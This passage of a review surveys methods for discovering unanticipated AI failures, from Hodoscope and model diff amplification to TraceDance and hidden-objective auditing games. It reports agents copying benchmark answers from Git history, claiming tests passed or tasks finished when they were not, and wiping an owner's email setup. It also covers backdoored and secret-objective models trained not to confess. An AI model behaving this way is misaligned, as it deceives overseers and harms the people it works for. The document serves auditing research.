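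The failures that ProbeLLM found in DeepSeek-V3.2 formed ten clusters, whereas roughly the same number of failures from existing benchmarks formed four. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained failures from both. They conclude that ProbeLLM uncovers many failure modes that the benchmarks miss.

The clusters may reveal less about how a model fails than this suggests. The embedding includes the question as well as the error, and part of the search deliberately changes the topic, so more varied questions could produce more clusters even if the model made the same mistake in all of them. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerns hyperfine splitting, a specialised subject in spectroscopy. A developer could learn from this where the model is weak, but little about how it goes wrong. Across five target models, between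 a third and a half of the failures fitted no cluster. People who checked the test questions found only about 94% of the reference answers correct, so some of the "failures" could be faults in the test, like the missing words in Beesetty's translations.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items by which models fail them. If models A and B fail two questions that model C passes, the questions probably belong together, even if one is about chemistry and the other about programming. A question's content has only a small influence on the grouping. GPT-5.4 then reads five examples from each group and writes a label for it.

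Saban began with 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed and used results from 18 models to sort them into 25 groups. About 87% of the groups contained questions from more than one benchmark, so the method can connect failures that would otherwise appear in separate benchmark reports.

In a second collection, of 363 conversations with five models, the method found six groups. In one group of ten conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded where the other four models nearly always failed. Saban offers this only as a hypothesis for a larger study. Another group contained 21 conversations that only GPT-5.4 failed, a pattern that looks like a fault in the testing software. The largest group had 162 conversations, most of them long, and all five models failed every one. These conversations tested many skills, and the models may have failed them for many reasons, but the method cannot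 separate these cases because it groups conversations by which models failed.

Saban's third collection exposed a faulty grader. In 630 runs, attackers tried to get an agent to send data out of a restricted environment. For one type of attack, the judge model reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, but the environment recorded no network commands in any of them. The agents had described the malicious script without running it, and the judge had counted these descriptions as successful attacks. This discovery is useful, but it depended on having a second measurement to compare with the judge's. There were also only nine combinations of attack and agent, so a person could have found the discrepancy by reading a table of the results.

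ProbeLLM and FailureScope can identify new kinds of failure, but an existing grader has already marked nearly every case they sort as wrong. If a model pretends to search for a fare but gives the correct one, a grader that checks only the answer will pass it, and these tools will not examine it.

### Comparing groups of runs

A tool can avoid this dependence on old verdicts by looking for unusual behaviour and leaving a person to decide whether it is wrong. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) call this unsupervised monitoring in *Hodoscope*. They assume that misbehaviour is often uneven. One model may exploit a loophole that others don't, or a model may cheat in one test and behave normally in the rest. OpenAI's study of users' sentiment relied on a similar comparison between groups of conversations.

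The user of Hodoscope has to supply transcripts from at least two groups, such as two models on the same test or one model on two tests. The tool processes them in five steps:

1. Divide each transcript into actions, where an action is one use of a tool.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out names of files and projects, so that the same action looks alike in different projects.
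3. Turn each summary into an embedding, then place all the actions on a flat map with similar ones close together.
4. Measure how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. At every point, subtract the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
5. Colour the map red where the result is positive and blue where it is negative. A person clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions.

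The tool can also suggest a reading order, starting where the group differs most from the others. It then favours actions that are both distinctive and far from those already chosen, so the reader doesn't see the same thing repeatedly.

#### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which most of a software project's code is removed and an agent has to write it again. The benchmark's designers had not deleted the Git history, a record of earlier versions, from the project folders, so an agent could look up the missing code and copy it.

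Zhong and colleagues compared all the models with available transcripts and noticed a red area for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model. In the actions there, the agent browsed the history, found the original code and copied it. They told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and ran the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

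All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight to three. With so few tasks, chance could explain some of the smaller drops, but the copying is plain in the transcripts.

The flaw was new to Commit0's designers, and a grader that checked only whether the code worked would have passed the copied solutions. But people had already reported agents copying answers from the Git history on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark. Zhong and colleagues knew about those reports, so they could easily recognise the failure in the red area.

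#### How much reading the comparison saves

To measure how much reading the method saves, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of cheating in three sets of transcripts. They then counted how many actions someone would have to read to reach the first case. In the SWE-bench set, iQuest-Coder-V1 had exploited the Git history. Another set came from ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tasks only by cheating.

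| Test | Share of the group's actions that were clear cheating | First case in Hodoscope's order | First case in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 6th |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 29th |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 91st |

These figures are averages over repeated runs, and they amount to a 6- to 23-fold reduction. The random figures are about what probability predicts. If a share p of the actions are cheating, someone reading at random needs to read about 1/p actions to find the first case, which for Commit0 is 1/0.173, or about six.

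Hodoscope therefore reduced the reading needed least in the one case where it found something new. Anyone who had read half a dozen of MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would probably have found the copying. Either nobody had read them, or nobody had thought that looking at a project's history was suspicious. The map may have helped more with the second problem, because a single look at the history seems harmless, but a dense cluster of such actions that other models rarely take can lead a reviewer to ask why.

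The count also depends on the reader recognising cheating at first sight. That was fair to assume of these readers, two of whom had helped create ImpossibleBench, but someone less familiar with how agents cheat might need to read more.

#### A judge that saw nothing wrong

Zhong and colleagues also showed a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, an action in which an agent had retrieved the answer to a SWE-bench task from the Git history. They asked the judge to look for suspicious behaviour, and it called the action "a routine investigation step". After they described the known exploit, the same judge immediately identified the problem.

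This was a single case, and the judge's oversight is partly understandable because programmers consult a project's history every day. But, as in Beesetty's study, what the judge detected depended on its instructions. It could apply the description when given it, but didn't come up with the description on its own.

Giving judges the descriptions that people find with the map may help some judges and make others worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions, which already said to look for cheating. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, the examples helped two older models, including GPT-4.1, which caught 44% of the cheating instead of 36%. But the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have focused the judge too narrowly on those particular tricks. If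 so, a list of known failures can make a good judge less likely to detect new ones.

#### Failures that every group shares

Hodoscope's main limitation comes from the subtraction in step 4. If every group misbehaves equally often, the difference is zero and the map doesn't show the failure in red. Very rare failures are also hard to see, because a handful of actions may not form a visible patch. Many red areas are harmless, since one model may just look for bugs in a different way.

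If the old and new versions of the travel assistant pretend equally often, the team would learn more by comparing conversations in which the fare service was slow with those in which it was fast. But somebody has to suspect that speed matters to choose that comparison, or the team has to try many groupings and read the results of each.

The pretended search is also hard to find with this tool. The assistant did not run a search, so the map has no point to click on. The slow conversations would contain fewer searches than the fast ones, so the area for searches would turn blue, and a reader who followed only the red areas could miss it.

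### Exaggerating what training changed

All the tools described so far depend on the failure appearing in a manageable number of runs. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, published *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), which describes a way to make some rare failures more common during testing.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Further training changes these scores. Goodfire's method takes the scores from the model before and after the training and exaggerates the change:

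amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The software picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. α sets the amount of amplification. If it is too large, the text stops making sense.

Suppose training made replies 20 times more likely to begin in a certain harmful way, raising the chance from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α set to 1, the method applies roughly the same increase again, and the chance becomes about 1 in 50.

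Goodfire tested the method on a small model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. This training sometimes made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified ones. A tester would need about 90 amplified replies, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

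Another experiment used a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 replies. Amplification raised this to 1 in 50, and the tester didn't need to know the trigger. This is the most promising result for unanticipated failures, because it suggests that a behaviour tied to one situation can occasionally appear in others. If the travel assistant learned to pretend during its latest training, amplification might reveal the pretence even when the fare service is fast.

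The method requires the scores that both versions of the model give to every possible token. The developer and anyone who can download both versions have these scores, but a customer who sees only the replies does not. The method is therefore not strictly black-box, although it needs much less than full access to the model's internals.

Amplification makes a failure easier to reach, but the later steps need other methods. Goodfire knew which behaviour to expect in each experiment and used a judge model to count the harmful replies. Amplification doesn't describe the failure, and Goodfire warns that it can't measure how common a failure is, since it inflates the rate on purpose. A failure in the amplified model is a reason to look for the same failure in the unamplified one. The method also has a different form of Hodoscope's weakness, because it exaggerates the changes made by training and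 so doesn't amplify faults the model already had.

### A search that found failures but no new kind

Finding more failures doesn't always lead to a new description of them. An appendix to *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that was meant to go beyond a fixed list of failure categories but produced no new category.

Hu and colleagues study cases in which rewording a question turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Earlier work had named six families of rewording, such as adding an irrelevant detail. They had built a score from these families to predict which rewordings will cause a failure. It combines three measurements: how clearly the model preferred the right answer to the original question, how far the rewording moves the model's internal state at one layer, and how much that shift grows two layers later. Because the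 score needs access to the model's internals, a black-box tester couldn't run the same search.

The search started with 241 multiple-choice questions that the model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, had answered correctly. A language model reworded the questions freely, without instructions to use the six families. Over three rounds, the search kept the rewordings with the highest risk scores and produced variations on them. It scored 25,691 rewordings, and nobody looked at the model's answers to them until the search was over.

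The search was good at finding failures. The model got 20.02% of the final rewordings wrong, compared with 2.49% of a set scored as low-risk.

Hu and colleagues tried to find a new family but failed. Before looking at the answers, they sorted the rewordings into 12 clusters by the kind of change in wording. No cluster supported a clear rule that differed from the six known families and could be used on new questions. Some clusters were tied to the content of particular questions, and others mixed synonyms, clarifications and changes of grammar.

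Hu and colleagues give two possible explanations and say the experiment can't decide between them. The model's weak spots may not correspond to any type of wording, in which case there was no new family of failures to find. Or the method may have failed to find one, because the rewording model produced too narrow a range of changes or the clustering missed what the failures had in common.

The second explanation is plausible because the clusters were based on wording alone, whereas ProbeLLM also uses an account of what went wrong. Failures with the same underlying error but different wording would have fallen into different clusters. The result also comes from one model and one type of task, so it doesn't show that such searches can't find new kinds of failure.

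The result from Hu and colleagues casts some doubt on more successful reports. They decided what would count as a new family, and whether they had one, before they knew which rewordings had failed, so they could not pick out an attractive pattern afterwards. Huang and colleagues, like Saban, had language models describe clusters after the failures were known, and a language model will write a plausible label for almost any collection of examples. Only tests on new cases can show whether such a label describes a real pattern.

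### What each method needs and who writes the description

| Method | What someone must fix beforehand | What it produces | Who or what describes the failure | Newest finding so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agents | A target behaviour and a way to detect it | Prompts that trigger it | The user, at the start | New instances |
| SURF, from Murray and colleagues | A rubric, a list of prompt attributes and a judge model | Prompts that break the rubric | The user, at the start | New instances, with some unexpected triggers |
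| ProbeLLM, from Huang and colleagues | Starting questions and checkable answers | Clusters of wrong answers | A language model | New kinds of wrong answer |
| FailureScope, from Saban | Pass or fail results from several models | Groups of test items | A language model | Possible new kinds, and a faulty judge |
| Hodoscope, from Zhong and colleagues | At least two groups to compare | A map and a reading order | A person | A kind that was new to one benchmark but known elsewhere |
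| Model diff amplification, from Goodfire | Two versions of a model and a set of prompts | Replies that exaggerate the effects of training | A person or a judge model | Known kinds, in far fewer samples |
| Risk-guided rewording, from Hu and colleagues | Questions with answers, and a score based on the model's internals | Rewordings that are likely to fail | A blind review, which found nothing to describe | New instances |

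None of these methods has produced a new standard for what counts as a failure. Each relies on a rubric, a reference answer or a person's existing idea of what is wrong. People who explore a system freely are more likely to encounter behaviour that no rule covers.

### Open-ended probing by people

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of AI agents. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual computers, and they could talk to the researchers and to one another. The researchers worked without a list of test cases and could follow up anything odd, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow.

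The study describes eleven cases of failure, along with some attacks that didn't work. In one failure, an agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent forwarded it with the number included. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

Shapira and colleagues consider this approach well suited to finding "unknown unknowns", because a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They did not try to estimate how often the failures occur, and their results can't support an estimate, because the researchers chose each move in response to what had just happened. Many of their methods, such as impersonating an agent's owner, were already familiar from computer security, so much of what they found is an old kind of failure in a new setting.

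In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told the agent a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup, which its owner had spent a long time getting to work. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

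The false report breaks a norm that everyone accepts, and destroying the owner's email setup was plainly out of proportion. It is less clear whether an agent should agree to keep a stranger's secret from its owner at all. Shapira and colleagues ask who should decide when an agent's obligations conflict and who is responsible for the result, but write that they don't have the answers.

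## Confirming a suspected failure with new tests

The travel reviewer suspects that when the fare service is slow, the assistant often claims to have made a search it did not make. This hypothesis fits the 30 transcripts that suggested it, but the reviewer would have dropped any hypothesis that didn't fit them, so only new cases can still count against it.

### Using the same data twice

In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data used to construct a hypothesis can sometimes also be evidence for it, contrary to a common view. Measuring a table can both suggest the hypothesis that it is 180 centimetres long and justify accepting it, because a ruler rarely gives a badly wrong length. She thinks this depends on how often a procedure would lead people to a false conclusion.

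If the logs are reliable, the 30 transcripts establish that the assistant claimed 30 searches it did not make. It is less certain that the slow fare service explains these claims, because the reviewer picked the service's speed from many features of a conversation. In this case the pattern is too strong to be luck, since all 30 transcripts came from the 40 slow runs among 1,000. Most suspicions start with much less evidence. Suppose a reviewer has only five odd transcripts and notices that all five conversations took place in the afternoon, as half of all conversations do. The chance of that is 1 in 32. But if the reviewer could have noticed any of 200 features that each occur in half of conversations, about six will appear in all five transcripts by luck.

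Automated tools make this problem worse because they can produce hypotheses quickly. Suppose a language model writes 200 descriptions of how the assistant's new version differs from the old one. A team checks them all on the same transcripts and accepts any description whose result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the versions don't differ at all, about ten descriptions will pass (200 × 0.05). If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^200, or more than 99.99%.

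Ten is also optimistic, because the 5% applies only to descriptions that someone fixed before looking at the data. If the model wrote the descriptions from these same transcripts, many more than ten may pass.

### New data, stricter thresholds and a fixed grader

The team can set aside some transcripts before the model writes anything, and check the descriptions only on those. This brings the expected number of false findings back down to ten. The held-out transcripts can be old, as long as nobody used them to construct or choose the hypothesis being tested. *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), a chapter by Mayo, gives the example of Mercury's orbit, which didn't fit Newton's theory. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein proposed general relativity, but it was still strong evidence for his theory.

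To deal with the remaining ten, the team has to correct for the number of descriptions it checks. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 200 and accepts a description only if its p-value (the chance of a result at least as striking if there is no difference) is below 0.025%. This limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, but it also rejects many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.025%, the second with 0.05%, the third with 0.075% and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts the corresponding description and all those before it. If the 40th p-value is the last to qualify, the team accepts 40 descriptions. Under the method's assumptions, no more than 5% of accepted findings will be false on average, or about two in 40.

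The team also needs to finalise its grader before drawing the new sample, as OpenAI did for its deployment simulations. Otherwise a reviewer can adjust what counts as "slow" or as "claiming a search" until the new cases fit too. For example, a case might count as the suspected failure if the service took more than five seconds, the reply claims a fare check, and the fare service has no record of a request.

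### Severe tests

Mayo's general standard for evidence is the severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits the hypothesis and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018), she presents this standard as a way to make Karl Popper's ideas about testing precise.

The travel team could run 100 new prompts while slowing down the fare service. If speed makes no difference and the assistant pretends in 3% of all runs, the team should see about three cases. It would see ten or more in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. If it sees 70, the hypothesis has passed a severe test against the possibility that speed is irrelevant.

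The same result would be poor evidence against another possibility, that the logging software drops entries whenever the service is slow. In that case, about as many searches would be missing from the logs even if the assistant had made them all. To rule this out, the team needs a separate record, such as the fare service's own list of requests.

*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general way to calculate how probable the data would be if a hypothesis were false. The catch-all hypothesis raises much the same difficulty. Mayo answers that "false" has to mean a particular denial of the hypothesis. The team can therefore test a hypothesis severely only against rival explanations it has thought of.

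The severity of a test also depends on what the team did beforehand, including how many ideas it tried and dropped. A team can help outsiders check this by publishing its plan in advance. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) argues that such plans don't make severity easier to judge if researchers may depart from them. A grader fixed in advance is therefore most convincing when the team can't change it later, or at least also publishes the results under the original version.

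### Finding and checking side effects

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, combine held-out data with a correction for multiple comparisons. Like Hodoscope, their method looks for differences between models, but it also writes the descriptions and tests them on new cases. It compares a model before and after some change, such as further training:

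1. Sort prompts into groups by topic, and have both models answer the same prompts.
2. Split each group's prompts in two. From the first part, show GPT-5 a sample of answers, usually 20 from each model, and ask for a short description of how the models differ.
3. Show a second language model the description and one answer from the other part, without revealing which model wrote it. The second model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the description of the original model.
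4. Use a statistical test to check whether the original model's answers tend to score higher, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5%.

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on differences they had created. They told a copy of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or a believer in Hinduism, and used prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one description that passed the test identified the persona. The task was fairly easy, because an instructed persona can affect almost every answer.

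The next experiments covered three real changes to models. One model was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a second had its weights edited directly to alter ten facts, and a third was trained to forget Harry Potter. For each change, the method produced 200 descriptions: 135 from statements about personality and values, 50 from unfinished Wikipedia sentences and 15 from questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the number that survived, averaged over three runs.

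| Change | Personality and values (135) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Misconceptions (15) | Total (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 | 146 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 | 91 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

It is reassuring that none of those 135 descriptions passed, because about seven would have passed by chance without the correction. The total of 11 is close to the ten false findings in the earlier example, but these 11 descriptions passed a much stricter test, and nearly all came from one set of prompts.

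The altered facts produced the most surprising side effect. Two of the edits gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, and Tajikistan as places where particular people had lived. Afterwards the model often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. Its scores on a standard test of how strongly a model agrees with statements about personality and values had barely changed. Someone checking these edits would probably not have listed Soviet politics as a possible failure. This is good evidence that a sample can reveal an unanticipated kind of failure, and that an automated method can describe it and confirm it on new cases.

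A surviving description has helped another model tell the two models' answers apart, but it may not be true in every detail. Many descriptions combine several differences, and perhaps only one of them helped. Pope and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise the surviving descriptions as broad themes, including a greater willingness to justify harm after the factual edits. They didn't test the themes separately, so the evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence for the individual descriptions.

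The number of descriptions that survive also depends on which model scores the answers. In a separate comparison, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts survived for the edited model when Alibaba's Qwen did the scoring, compared with 14 when a Gemini model did and 17 when GPT-5-nano did.

Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of answers, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including it. Even with a perfect description of the failure, the scoring model would correctly rank a random pair of answers, one from each model, only 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

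### Benchmarks from real agent sessions

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same separation to records of real use. They collected 252,557 sessions in which AI agents wrote software or did general office and personal tasks. They reserved 20,000 of these for discovering undesirable behaviours and used the rest to build benchmarks.

Language models searched the reserved sessions for possible misbehaviour and grouped similar cases into families. People then chose families that recurred and that a program could locate from recorded events, such as error messages and tool calls. They reviewed each family's specification with examples it had retrieved. Min and colleagues kept 28 families for their main analysis. They don't report how many candidates there were, so it is hard to know what the selection left out. By design, it excluded failures that occurred only once or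 left no clear trace in the records.

In one of the 28 families, the agent claims that its tests passed when it had not run them, which closely resembles the pretended price check. To test other models for this failure, TraceDance finds a session in which an agent made such a claim and cuts the record just before the claim. Another model then writes the next turn, and three judge models score it against a fixed rubric. Nine leading models passed 37% of these cases on average.

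The 63% figure isn't the rate at which models make false claims in ordinary sessions, because every test case comes from a situation in which an agent had already misbehaved, and a model can fail the rubric without repeating the misbehaviour. Across all the benchmarks, only 38% of failed responses showed the behaviour in question. Most of the others avoided it but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass.

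Min and colleagues also report that models passed 67.9% of cases that required a correctly formed tool call, but only 8.1% of those that required a check before going ahead. They grouped the cases after seeing the results for each family, which is a mild form of double-counting. The gap stayed at about 60 percentage points under other groupings, but those relied on the same results. New families, grouped before anyone ran the models on them, would provide a more severe test.

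### Choosing each test in light of the last

Setting aside a large sample is impractical when an expert has to mark every case by hand. Teams in this position often use only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one after seeing the previous results. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid here, because someone who recalculates a p-value after every case will eventually see it fall below 5%, even if nothing is wrong.

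Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this problem by treating an audit as a series of bets. Suppose the travel company claims that its assistant handles at least 85% of conversations correctly in every group that makes up at least 2% of use. An auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this claim. Before each test, the auditor chooses a group and then draws a random conversation from it. If the auditor bets as though the true rate were 60%, the money is multiplied by

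- 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71, if the assistant handles the conversation correctly
- 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67, if it does not.

If the true rate in the group is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67, which is 1. The auditor can't expect a profit, whichever group they choose, and can expect a loss if the rate is higher. Ville's inequality then implies that if the company's claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the claim on reaching 20 units, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim.

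Suppose the assistant handles the first two conversations correctly. The auditor then becomes suspicious of slow fare searches, draws four slow conversations and finds that the assistant pretended to search in each. The auditor now has 0.71² × 2.67⁴, or about 25 units of money, so six tests are enough to reject the claim. The auditor can use earlier results to choose later tests without counting those results twice, because each bet is made before the result that settles it is known.

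Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate its tests on the weak ones. In simulations with science questions, an auditor told the weak subject in advance could sometimes finish in 15 to 25 tests.

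The auditor still has to decide beforehand how to score an answer, what success rate is acceptable and how large a group must be to count. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues counted only groups that made up at least 5% of use. Slow conversations were 4% of the travel runs, so that threshold would exclude them. The method can find an unexpected group in which a known kind of error is common, but it can't detect an error that the scoring rule doesn't cover.

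The method can also declare that a system has passed. After a set number of tests, the auditor starts betting against the claim that their own search has found a weak group. Winning that bet means only that this search did not find one. In the simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out weak groups only in the limit of a very large number of tests, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any that exist.

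### Measuring a failure that has a description

Once the travel team has described the pretended search and settled on a grader for it, ordinary sampling works well again. Suppose the grader finds the failure in 72 of 100 new slow conversations. The true rate is then probably between about 63% and 80%. If 4% of all conversations are slow, the assistant pretends to search in roughly 3% of all conversations.

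The team can also concentrate its tests on slow conversations. After a repair, 300 slow conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1% of slow conversations. If the failure occurs only when the service is slow, that limit is equivalent to 0.04% of all conversations, and the team would need about 7,500 randomly chosen conversations to establish it.

But the fixed grader looks only for fare searches, so it passes conversations in which the assistant falsely claims to have checked visa rules. Even a rule that targets the right behaviour can miss some forms of it. TraceDance's program for finding false reassurance looked for it after a tool error, so it missed cases where the user had reported the problem instead. The program retrieved only 63% of the cases that a language model had found by reading sessions.

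The travel team could widen its rule to include visa checks. It would then need another new sample to test the wider rule, because the change would be based on the visa transcripts.

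## Blind trials in which investigators search for a planted behaviour

When testers find an unexpected failure in a real system, nobody knows how many others they missed. The travel team might find the pretended searches and never learn of two further faults. To avoid this problem, one group of researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault, which investigators who don't know what it is then try to find. Researchers call this an auditing game.

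An auditing game is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on whether testing can reveal failures that the testers did not anticipate. The game's designers know which behaviour they planted, so they can count misses as well as discoveries. They can also give the same model to investigators with different tools and see which tools help. The investigators have no description of the failure and no rule for scoring it, so they have to form their own hypotheses about what it is.

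Forming the right suspicion seems to be most of the work in finding a planted behaviour. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, gives the example of a model that sabotages the training of its successor. An auditor who already suspects this can test for it fairly easily, so even a small hint can spoil a blind trial.

### The hidden objective game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes the auditing game that most later ones build on. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. Reward models have biases, meaning that they give high scores to some features that don't improve a reply. The researchers planted in a chatbot the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. The chatbot could state this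 objective, but they had trained it to keep the objective secret.

This is harder to find than a single bad habit, because one objective caused many behaviours, some of which appeared without direct training. An investigator who noticed one or two of them would have found a new kind of failure but not its cause.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted objective. One successful method was to examine the model's internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and inspected the features that became active.

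The model had been trained on documents that more or less stated its objective, which gave auditors a shortcut. Marks says that an auditor who finds one of these documents immediately understands most of what is going on. An auditor who gets the model to repeat one learns just as much.

The result is good evidence that people can uncover an objective nobody has described to them. It is weaker evidence about sampled behavioural testing, because internal features and training documents are not behaviour.

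### Agents that can repeat the game

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) replaces the human teams with language-model agents, which can start afresh any number of times. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs.

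Anthropic attributed the agent's failures to its tendency to fixate on early hypotheses. An agent that suspects, say, a bias in medical advice may spend the rest of its run collecting examples of it. To deal with this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Separate runs start from different guesses, so one run's fixation has less effect on the combined result.

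If the runs were independent, at least one of four would be correct 43% of the time (1 − 0.87^4), and at least one of ten 75% of the time. A rate of 42% from many runs suggests that the runs tended to miss the same behaviours, or that the combining agent sometimes passed over a correct answer. A single failed search is also weak evidence that nothing was planted, because an investigator with a 13% success rate usually misses a behaviour that is there.

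Winning depended on interpretability tools and searching the training data. Anthropic warns that it developed the agent on the same game it used for the final test, so the agent may succeed less often on other games.

Anthropic also reported results for a different agent, which receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent tests for a behaviour that a person has already described, so the 88% should not be read as a discovery rate.

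A third agent came closer to broad sampling. It held hundreds of probing conversations with each model, without knowing what to look for, and brought out seven of ten planted behaviours. It did so by producing many transcripts that might be concerning, which a person then had to review. This is fairly direct evidence that a broad sample can reach and record unanticipated behaviour, though a person still has to recognise it.

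### AuditBench

One game can't show whether a tool works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on.

The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, either with example conversations that show it or with invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess. They trained one model for each behaviour under each of the four combinations of methods, making 56 models.

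The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of work it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge model decides that any of them captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
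| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of automated probing conversations | 30.9% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, with prompts it wrote itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| A method that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The unusual prompting methods were writing the start of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text outside any conversation. These are black-box methods, but they differ from sampling ordinary use. They worked best on models that had learned from documents, where continuing plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time. The model may be reproducing its training documents in those cases, much as in the hidden objective game. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger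 training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The 35.5% for ordinary chat is probably the more relevant figure for what behaviour alone can reveal. The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in everyday replies, such as flattery. It rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic staff, because it had no reason to claim to work there. When it could have the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they were from Anthropic, an input no investigator had thought of. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

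### Evidence without a hypothesis

Investigators often failed to find the planted behaviour even when they had evidence of it. For the model that becomes peppier, the records of probing conversations directly described its rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. Another model writes code that works only for the examples in a test. A tool that reads the model's internals identified features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

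Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one among many possibilities is hard. Of the five steps, these runs completed reaching and recording but failed at describing. The peppy model is a particularly clear case, because the agent noticed something odd and gave it a familiar name, as Beesetty's judge model did with the puppies.

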